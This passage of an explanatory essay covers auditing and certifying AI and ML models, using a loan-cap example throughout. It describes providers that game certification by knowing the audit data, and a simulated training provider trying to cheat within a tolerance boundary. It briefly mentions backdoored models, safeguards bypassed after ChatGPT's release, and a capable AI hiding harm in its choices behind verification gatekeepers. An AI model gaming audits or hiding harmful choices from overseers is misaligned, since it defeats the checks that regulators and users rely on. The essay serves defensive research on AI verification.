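2. The lender commits to its model.
3. The auditor draws the test cases.
4. The lender proves that the committed model passes.
5. The lender starts making decisions and ties each one to the same commitment.

Hu and colleagues also fix a stopping threshold in advance for their image-fetching agent, and the last certificate in each run must match it.

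A boundary can be fixed in advance and still kept secret. If a bank announced that it reviews every payment above 9,000, fraudsters would keep their payments just below that amount. The bank can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the figure and open it for an auditor later.

### A true proof about the wrong data

In cryptographic model certification, a provider proves to an auditor that its committed model has some property, such as accuracy or fairness, without revealing the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examine what such a proof establishes. Let h be the model, S the set of audit cases and t the highest acceptable error rate. For accuracy, the proof concerns a certification predicate f:

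f(h, S) = 1 if h is wrong on at most a fraction t of the cases in S

The regulator wants a different property, F, which concerns everyone the model will judge:

F(h) = 1 if h is wrong on at most a fraction t of the population from which the cases come

Soundness guarantees that f is true for this S. The commitment guarantees that the lender can't switch models later. Neither guarantees F.

Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knew the audit data could pass the audit with over 99% accuracy yet score below 30% on fresh data from the same source. They found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable.

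Three of those six are conditional cases, because their designers didn't specify the audit in enough detail to be sure. They did suggest using public test sets, which any provider could study beforehand. The most extreme gaps came from decision trees, a simple kind of model that lenders often use. A neural network trained on employment data averaged 88.8% on the audit cases and 69.8% on others, a smaller gap, but still serious for a regulator relying on the certificate.

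The proofs in these schemes are mathematically correct, which Luck and colleagues don't dispute, but they support a weaker claim than most readers would assume. The same problem affects the benchmark certificate for the lender's 5,000 old applications, because the lender already knew all of them when it built the model.

### Commit, sample, prove

As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose that the provider first commit to its model. The auditor then draws fresh cases at random and sends them to the provider, which proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the pass mark on them. Because the auditor draws the cases after the commitment, they are independent of both the model and its training data.

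The security definition has four parts. A provider whose model has the property F should pass the audit, except with small probability. The provider can't change the model after committing to it. The auditor learns nothing about the model beyond the result. A model that falls clearly short of F should fail with high probability, even if the provider ignores every instruction about how to train it.

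The word "clearly" is necessary because no finite sample can distinguish a true error of 3% from one of 3.01%. The definition therefore allows a margin δ. The auditor accepts an observed error of up to t + δ, and acceptance supports the claim that the true error is at most t + 2δ. A model whose true error is between t and t + 2δ may pass or fail.

To see how strong this is, suppose the auditor draws 1,000 fresh cases and passes the lender if the model is wrong on 30 or fewer, which is 3%. Suppose the true error is 8%. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the error rate in n independent cases falls short of the true rate by d or more:

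probability ≤ e^(−2nd²)

Here n is 1,000 and d is 0.05, so 2nd² is 5. Since e⁻⁵ is about 0.0067, a model with a true error of 8% or more passes with probability at most 0.7%. Luck and colleagues use a version of the inequality that allows for errors in both directions, which doubles the limit to 1.3%.

The calculation is valid only if the lender built the model before it knew the 1,000 cases. Otherwise, the model's success on them would not have been a matter of chance, and the inequality would not apply.

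The calculation also assumes that the lender makes only one attempt. A lender that could submit 100 bad models, each with a 0.7% chance of passing, would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one through. The auditor should therefore publish failures as well as passes, or limit the number of attempts.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any error rate. An exact calculation shows that a model with a true error of only 5% would pass this audit less than 0.2% of the time. But an honest lender whose model has a true error of exactly 3% would fail it nearly half the time.

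A larger sample solves this. With 40,000 cases and δ = 1%, the auditor can accept an observed error of up to 4%. A model with a true error of 3% or less then passes, and one above 5% fails, each with a probability of at least 99.9%.

Auditing a model for fairness takes more data than auditing it for accuracy. To compare approval rates for two groups, the auditor must estimate both rates, and the size of the smaller group limits the precision. If only 500 of 10,000 cases come from the smaller group and δ is 2%, the formula in Luck and colleagues gives an upper limit of 2.7 on the probability that an unfair model passes, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

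### Finding fresh cases

An audit normally reveals its cases to the provider, so the next version of the model needs new ones. A lender that retrained every month and used 40,000 cases for each audit would need 480,000 a year. New cases are especially hard to get for loans, because nobody knows for a year or more whether a borrower will repay, and nobody ever learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

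Luck and colleagues suggest two other options. The parties can keep the cases hidden during the audit by using secure multiparty computation, a family of methods for computing a joint result from private inputs. Or the auditor can keep checking real customers' queries after deployment. FairProof avoids the problem by certifying the decision about each applicant without any test set, though it provides no assurance before deployment.

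In an earlier protocol by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model, the client commits to a test set, and both put money in escrow. The client then reveals the test set. If the provider can't prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the client pays. Because the client has already committed to the test set, it can't swap in harder cases to avoid paying.

A provider may know all the possible test cases as long as it can't tell which ones the auditor checks. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor and provider agree on a large candidate set. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches the model's answers by private information retrieval, a method that hides which entries the auditor reads. To pass reliably, the provider has to make the model fair across the whole candidate set. The result extends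 to real applicants only if the candidate set resembles them.

When evaluating each case takes a lot of time or money, for instance because a person has to grade the answer, the provider could do most of the evaluations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives protocols in which the provider evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/g, where g is the precision of the claim. For a precision of 1%, the provider would evaluate roughly 10,000 cases and the auditor roughly 100, ignoring constant factors.

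In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) certify a measurement that needs no test data. They nudge a model's weights in a series of small random steps and measure how much its error on the training data rises. Models whose error stays low throughout tend to do better on new data. Proving this measurement took about 89 minutes for VGG-11, an image classifier. They estimate that proving every step of its training would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

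Their measure also flagged some overfitted models and models with hidden backdoors that test accuracy had not revealed. But it gives no error rate, and it requires authentic training data. Tan and colleagues explicitly exclude providers that invent or alter their data, which are the ones Luck and colleagues worry about. A regulator could reasonably use the measure as an extra check on a lender whose data comes from an independent credit bureau. If a lender supplies its own data, I would not accept the measure in place of fresh cases.

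Fresh test cases can't certify everything either. A claim of differential privacy, for example, is about the training data itself, because it limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in that data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so a provider could prove its data came from real, distinct people. They leave the details to future work.

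### A tolerance measured before the run

A tolerance is hard to fix in advance because the rule alone doesn't show how much results will differ between computers when nobody cheats, so someone has to measure the difference. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for training runs, where a customer pays a cloud company to train a model on the customer's data and wants to know that the company didn't skip steps or plant hidden behaviour.

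OVIG's verifiers rerun random parts of the training and compare gradients, the lists of numbers that determine how each weight should change at a step. Honest machines produce slightly different gradients because of rounding. Before the run, the customer measures these differences:

- It runs the declared training for a short time and repeats it on several types of graphics card.
- For each number in the gradient, it records the largest difference between honest runs.
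- It sorts these differences and notes the values at fixed percentiles, such as the 50th and the 95th.
- It multiplies the values by a safety factor of 3 and publishes them on a blockchain.

The result is the acceptance boundary. If the median honest difference was 2 millionths, the boundary at the median is 6 millionths. A part of the run passes only if both its absolute and relative differences stay within the boundary at every percentile. The test uses percentiles because a single average, though easier to compute, could hide a large change to a few numbers.

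The company commits to its training record before it learns which parts the verifiers will rerun. It knows the boundary from the start, so it can check that the terms are reasonable before accepting the job. In one configuration, rerunning 5% of the training added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting calibration.

Su and colleagues first tested boundaries without the safety factor. They calibrated each one on 100 steps and applied it to the next 3,000 honest steps. The worst false-alarm rate was 0.433%, or 13 steps. With the safety factor, a boundary calibrated on a set of maths problems wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest intervals when applied to general instructions, while one calibrated on general instructions raised no false alarms on the maths problems.

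In the configuration above, the verifiers check 25 intervals, and one rejection costs the company its fee and part of its deposit. If each honest interval had an independent 1.1% chance of failing, about 24% of honest runs would fail. Su and colleagues assume a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for a whole job when they calculate deposits, which would be far too low for a customer who reused a poorly matched boundary.

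Widening the boundary reduces false alarms but gives a dishonest company more room to cheat. To measure how much, Su and colleagues simulated a company that knew the boundary and tried to change 100 chosen predictions while staying within it. In Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the company changed 86 of the predictions with no boundary and none within the boundary. This is good evidence that the boundary blocks that method of cheating, but the simulation lasted only 100 training steps, and the cost estimates assume a million. Nobody has ruled out that tiny permitted changes could add up over a full run.

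A customer can also reduce storage by lengthening the replayed intervals. Rounding differences then have more time to grow, so the boundary may have to be looser. Su and colleagues recommend choosing the longest interval that keeps false alarms and the strongest known attack below limits set beforehand.

New hardware, numerical software or training settings may produce larger differences between honest runs, so the customer should recalibrate the boundary after such a change and before the next run. Adjusting the boundary after a rejection would defeat its purpose.

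Mathematics can set part of a tolerance without calibration. *TAO* (2025) gives each operation in a network a theoretical cap on its rounding error. If a result exceeds the cap, a single proof settles the dispute. If it doesn't, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the result falls within tighter, measured thresholds. The cap doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but it must cover the worst case, so it is too loose to catch small deviations.

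### Who should set the rule

The strongest argument for having a regulator set the rule is that it doesn't profit from individual decisions. Avni and colleagues propose that a named authority publish its rule as a predicate. Every lender would then have to meet the same rule, and applicants would know whom to blame for a bad one. But a regulator can publish only what it can state exactly, it changes rules slowly, and a mistake in its predicate affects every lender at once. It is also badly placed to set numerical tolerances, which depend on each company's hardware.

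Providers know their own systems best, and some limits have to vary with the use. Koomullil has whoever deploys a system publish an acceptance policy separately from its certificates. The policy states, for example, the minimum support and maximum contradiction allowed for an answer, and a medical tool would need different limits from a creative-writing tool. Because the policy is separate, outsiders can see that a company accepts 20% contradiction even if all its certificates are valid, but they can't make it choose a stricter limit. Zhou's proposal that each AI agent declare its own replay tolerance has the same weakness, because a company that plans to substitute a cheaper model benefits from a loose tolerance.

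In OVIG, the customer sets the boundary, which makes sense because the customer suffers if the training is bad. But the customer also has a reason to cheat, since they don't pay for a job that fails the audit. Setting the boundary slightly too tight could let them reject acceptable work without paying. Su and colleagues assume that the customer calibrates honestly, and they let the customer delegate the calibration. They also make the process public so that a committee can repeat it.

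A committee is useful for checking someone else's measurement. Both OVIG and TAO rely on a majority vote, and an OVIG committee with an honest majority can catch a customer who submits a false calibration. Its members can still collude, and few outsiders would notice if they all used the same faulty software. I would not let a committee change the boundary after seeing the result it is judging, since it could then approve or reject anything.

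These arguments favour dividing the work. For loans, the regulator would set the repayment cap and the maximum error rate. The lender would propose a tolerance for replay, with measurements that the auditor could repeat on its own machines. The auditor would draw the test cases. No party would then control both a boundary and the result measured against it. This takes more coordination than leaving everything to the lender, and is probably not worth the trouble for a low-risk use such as recommending films.

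### New rules and old certificates

Suppose the regulator lowers the cap from 35% to 30% on 1 July. The March loan, with a repayment of 1,000 and an income of 3,000, has a valid certificate for the old rule. It fails the check under the new rule because 100 × 1,000 is more than 30 × 3,000. The certificate is still correct for the old rule, and the lender followed the rule that applied in March. But a bank that may buy only loans that meet the 30% cap can't rely on the certificate.

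A record has to identify the exact rule. In *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising AI agents' actions, each log entry commits to the policy in force when the system made the decision. Recording only a name, such as "lending policy 2026", would be weaker because a lender could edit the text and keep the name.

A commitment to a rule's text doesn't show when the rule applied. A lender could keep two versions, with caps of 35% and 40%, and cite whichever suits the loan. To prevent this, the rule-setter should publish each version in a transparency log, with a start date no earlier than its publication date. An auditor can then look up the one version in force on a given date.

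Fixing the policy version lets an auditor repeat old decisions. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) states that its rule engine, which controls what companies' AI agents may do, always produces the same decision when given the same request, policy version, evidence and threshold, interpreted in the same way. Its certificates also help test updates. Before changing the cap, a lender could run the new rule on last year's loans and see which decisions would differ.

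An old certificate should not authorise a new action. VeriWeave Govern treats certificates as explanations and requires a live check against the current request and policy before an agent acts. *Provable Compliance* (2026) instead sets a time limit on each signed compliance decision and a separate limit on the age of each fact behind it. A proof of identity might remain valid for years, while a statement of income might need replacing after three months.

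Corrections need more care than ordinary changes. If the regulator accidentally published a cap of 53% instead of 35%, lenders could hold thousands of valid certificates for loans the regulator never meant to allow. The regulator should add a corrected version and leave the faulty one in the log. Auditors can then find the affected loans and recheck the stored figures, which takes little work for a repayment cap. Whether to penalise those lenders is a legal question that can't be settled by checking the certificates.

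Changing the model takes more work, because a certificate of 97% accuracy applies only to the weights the lender committed to. After even slight retraining, the lender needs a new commitment and another set of fresh cases.

### What would settle the dispute

The order in which models and test data should be committed is close to settled. Luck and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) prove that the right order works and demonstrate what can happen without it. It is still uncertain how often real providers benefit from the wrong order, whether deliberately or by accident. Auditors could find out by retesting models on fresh cases after they have passed on known data. If scores rarely dropped by more than a point or two, regulators could reserve fresh data for the riskiest uses. If scores often dropped by ten points, regulators should not accept any certificate based on a public test set.

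Three groups, one working for the provider, one for the customer and one for neither, should each calibrate a tolerance boundary for the same job without seeing the others' results. Another team would then run the job honestly many times on different hardware and count each boundary's false alarms, while a team of attackers tried to do as much damage as possible within each boundary. If the three boundaries gave similar results, it would matter little who set them. If the provider's boundary allowed far more damage, or the customer's rejected far more honest work, the neutral group should do the calibration.

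Someone with the authority to set the repayment cap has to publish it before lending starts, because experiments can't decide what it should be. A 30% cap protects some borrowers from debts they can't afford and denies loans to others who would have repaid. The lender, the applicants and the regulator can measure those effects and still disagree about the right figure.

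## What a valid certificate leaves unproved

A borrower may still have a bad loan even if the lender, applicants and regulator agree on a 35% cap, the regulator publishes it in time, and the loan's certificate passes every check. The rule may ignore something that matters to her, the income in the record may be false, or the validator may have a bug. Sceptics think certificates mainly make people more confident despite these gaps. Defenders reply that a certificate at least shows people what they are still taking on trust.

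### A valid certificate for an overpriced loan

The applicant wants to borrow 12,000, and the lender has three offers:

| Term | Monthly repayment | Share of income | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 1,250 | 41.7% | 12,500 |
| 13 months | 1,000 | 33.3% | 13,000 |
| 20 months | 750 | 25% | 15,000 |

The rule excludes the first offer and allows the other two. If the model picks the 20-month loan, the certificate is valid and the repayment is well below the cap, but she pays 2,000 more than she needed to.

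The regulator used the monthly share as a proxy for affordability because it is easy to measure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a proxy can match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A model trained to approve as many loans as possible under the cap would learn to stretch the loans over more months.

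The regulator could add a limit on the total cost, but the model could still choose among the loans that meet both limits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, considers a very capable system that hides something harmful in such a choice. It suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If the rule required the shortest term within the cap, only the 13-month loan would pass.

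That works only if somebody can write down which answer is best. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Namjoshi and Zuck, leaves open how to certify a model whose specification is imprecise. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several partial answers to this question.

When the learned part of a system is hard to specify, one option is to specify the whole system instead. Engineers can define what it means for a car to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly which images show one. Another option is a conservative rule that guarantees safety but rejects some good answers. For example, a lender could require savings of 13,000 from anyone borrowing 12,000. This would make default much less likely, but hardly anyone with such savings would need the loan.

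A developer could also train a model to learn the specification from human judgements. But many different rules can fit the same judgements, and the learned rule is usually another network that nobody can read. A certificate would then prove that one model satisfies a specification learned by another. None of these methods supplies an exact definition of a tumour, so the question remains open for the X-ray.

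### Certifying what happens next

The regulator really wants to know whether the borrower will manage to repay, which depends on events after the decision. Dalrymple and colleagues want certificates to cover outcomes like this. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
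- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a lower bound on a probability. Suppose a lender proves, from a model of household finances, that the borrower can make all 13 repayments. If the model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong in any month, then by the formula in the proposal, the probability that she can is at least 0.99¹³, or about 88%. For a mortgage with 300 monthly repayments, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 5%.

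Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory eventually cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that models of bridges give engineers estimates, not guarantees. He supports using formal methods for software. The lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars had a formal guarantee that bugs in its code would not make it fail, but nobody proved that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave roughly 80% of the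 risk.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data, which is hard to collect. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes.

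The co-author replies that a useful model can be much less precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. Similarly, biologists could rule out infection by checking whether any protein in the virus would let it into a human cell, without predicting how often the patient coughs. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the co-author admits that the larger defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities.

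A system's guarantee depends on the world model being right, so monitoring the system is still useful. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought it pointless to monitor a system that has a guarantee, and also called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

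The first objection is harder to answer, because a proof about the real world needs a range wide enough to contain the actual outcome and narrow enough to support a decision. A lender can safely predict that a borrower's income next year will be between zero and a million, but this doesn't help it decide on the loan. If it assumes that her income will fall by at most 10%, it can prove something useful, but the assumption could be false if she loses her job.

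The reply concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, so nobody should expect a guarantee that a particular borrower will repay. A bound on total defaults across 10,000 loans is more plausible because individual differences partly average out, but the model would still have to allow for a recession that hits many borrowers at once.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying specific threats directly. But moving the problem can help if someone checks the model's assumptions. An economist can compare the assumption "incomes fall by at most 10%" with employment records, whereas the same assumption hidden in a trained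 network may go unnoticed.

A proof that a system is protected from attack doesn't show that it won't harm others. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another participant accepted this argument for proofs that software resists attacks. But suppose the software sends harmless-looking requests to an old database server with an unknown bug, elsewhere on the internet. To prove that the requests will never trigger the bug, someone would first have to specify how that server can fail.

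### The programme today

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing the approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA first planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

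According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. She also considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

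The first application of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now cybersecurity. In September 2026, the programme invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about attackers. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system.

This change brings the programme closer to the software work that Dickson expected to succeed. But ARIA attributes it to AI progress and international politics, not to a failure to build world models, so it doesn't clearly prove him right. The programme still aims to reach energy grids and medical devices.

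Software also provides the best evidence for the defenders. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme whose verified components included the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This shows that a proof can be worth having even if it covers only part of a machine.

Ammann shares two of Dickson's concerns. As AI systems take over more of the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will therefore have to examine the specs and assumptions more carefully. She also says that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them and not another one.

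Proofs of inference and hardware attestation can give a chatbot's user some way to know this, so Dickson overstates the case when he says there is none. But he is right that, for a physical machine, somebody would also have to inspect the wiring for defects and hidden additions. The reply to his critique also accepts that cryptographic authentication requires trustworthy hardware.

### When the income is false

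If the applicant earns 2,500 a month but her recorded income is 3,000, her repayment of 1,000 is 40% of what she earns. The certificate for the 35% rule is still valid, because it concerns the recorded figure. A zero-knowledge proof can make the mistake harder to notice by hiding the recorded income from people who might have questioned it.

The same problem affects proofs about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to observe. They recommend allowing for uncertainty in those observations, but Dickson criticises them for leaving such a difficult problem in a footnote.

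Allowing for uncertainty is easy in the loan example. A repayment of 1,000 satisfies the rule for any income of at least 2,858, so the lender can certify the loan for that whole range without establishing that the borrower earns exactly 3,000. Someone still has to vouch that her real income is in the range.

A signed document identifies who vouched for its contents. Avni and colleagues use such documents as inputs to their proofs. If an employer signs a payslip for 3,000, an auditor can confirm that the applicant didn't alter the amount, and knows whom to question if the figure is false.

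Genuine documents can mislead by omission. Suppose the cap covers all debts, and the applicant doesn't mention another loan that costs her 400 a month. Every document she submits is true, but her total repayments are 46.7% of her income. A signed statement from a credit bureau would help if the bureau knew about the other loan.

Sensors can sign measurements in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their private keys when they detect tampering, so nobody can open one and use its key to sign false readings. But a person can make a sensor's readings misleading without touching its electronics. If a worker puts an ice pack next to the thermometer in a vaccine store, the thermometer signs a correct reading of the cold air around it while the vaccines get too warm. Extra sensors elsewhere in the store and surprise inspections would make this harder.

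### When the validator is wrong

Mistakes in validators are not just a theoretical worry, as the error in LEDA's matching checker showed. Cryptographic validators are much more complicated.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of security flaws in SNARKs, found that soundness bugs tend to be severe. They typically arise when a programmer leaves out one of the equations that a valid computation must satisfy. If the programmer had forgotten the lookup table for the lender's small network, the validator could have accepted that 9 divided by 4 is 75, even though the cryptography worked correctly. According to the survey, a bug in a compiler or in the proof software can also undermine an application whose equations are correct.

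Zcash, a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep payments private, had a flaw of this severity from its launch in 2016. In March 2018, a cryptographer working for its developers discovered that the proof system could let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. The developers replaced the proof system that October and announced the flaw in February 2019. They reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

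Hardware attestation has failed too. In August 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw in Intel processors that could expose the keys that enclaves use to sign their attestations. Intel issued processor updates and renewed the attestation keys.

Proof assistants are smaller and more carefully checked, but they also have bugs. Rocq's developers maintain a public list of critical bugs, including some that made it possible to prove a false statement. The list shows which versions each bug affected and which release fixed it, so if a certificate names its validator's version, an auditor can find out whether to check the proof again. Documented failures of neural-network verifiers include the rounding counterexamples that Cordeiro and colleagues cite.

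Even a correct validator depends on the hardware it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They favour extending proofs to the processors and sensors, which would remove some assumptions but add others about how the manufacturer built the chips.

An easier precaution is to use more than one validator. Namjoshi and Zuck point out that a certificate depends only on the specification, so several independent tools can check it. If two validators each wrongly accept one bad certificate in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one bad certificate in a million.

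That figure is too optimistic if the validators share code or if their programmers misread the rule in the same way. An attacker who can try many certificates also doesn't have to rely on random errors, and may find an invalid certificate that both validators accept. Two validators are still better than one, especially if different teams wrote them from the published rule.

### Whether people trust certificates too much

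Better validators won't help a bank that misunderstands what they check. If the bank sees a valid certificate for the 35% rule and stops reading payslips, it may buy more bad loans than before. Jin and colleagues had the same worry about their guardrail certificate, and Cullen and colleagues had it about robustness certificates.

Website certificates have a similar limit. A certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the address it asked for and set up an encrypted connection. It doesn't show that the site's owner is honest, and fraudsters can get certificates for their sites too. For years, browsers displayed a padlock when the connection was secure, but in a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants correctly understood what it meant. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a more neutral icon in 2023.

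The padlock study measured understanding, not behaviour, so people who misread the symbol may still have been careful with their money. Its participants were also ordinary internet users, while a bank's auditor has training and a financial reason to read the details.

A controlled experiment with professional loan buyers would be more informative. Each buyer would receive 100 loan files, ten of them with false incomes that the payslips reveal, and too little time to check everything. Researchers would randomly assign the buyers to three groups:

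- The first group would see no certificates.
- The second would see a valid certificate for the 35% rule with each file.
- The third would see the same certificates with a note that nobody had checked the incomes.

If sceptics are right, buyers in the second group will open fewer payslips than those in the first and accept more false incomes. If defenders are right, the certificates will save buyers from checking the arithmetic, so buyers will spend more time on payslips and catch more false incomes. The third group would show whether a plain warning is enough to prevent overconfidence.

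### Evidence that would change minds

ARIA's red-team exercises could change the minds of both sceptics and supporters of software verification. Sceptics should become more optimistic if verified components repeatedly survive attacks that defeat comparable ordinary software, and if the proofs remain practical to produce as the components grow. If attackers break verified components as often as ordinary ones by violating the proofs' assumptions, supporters should accept that the proofs add little security in practice.

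Results on software would not settle whether anyone can certify outcomes in the physical world. To test that, developers would have to publish a world model and a bound on failures before deploying a system, such as a controller for part of an electricity grid. An independent group would then count the failures over several years, including those during unusual weather or after equipment changes. If the bound was low enough to be useful and the failures stayed within it, Dickson would have good reason to reconsider. His objection would still hold if developers could meet their bounds only by making them too loose to guide decisions.

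Investigators could take a large sample of bad certified loans and trace each one to a poor rule, a false input or a faulty validator. If most relied on false income figures, lenders should spend any additional money on checking payslips rather than on better proofs.
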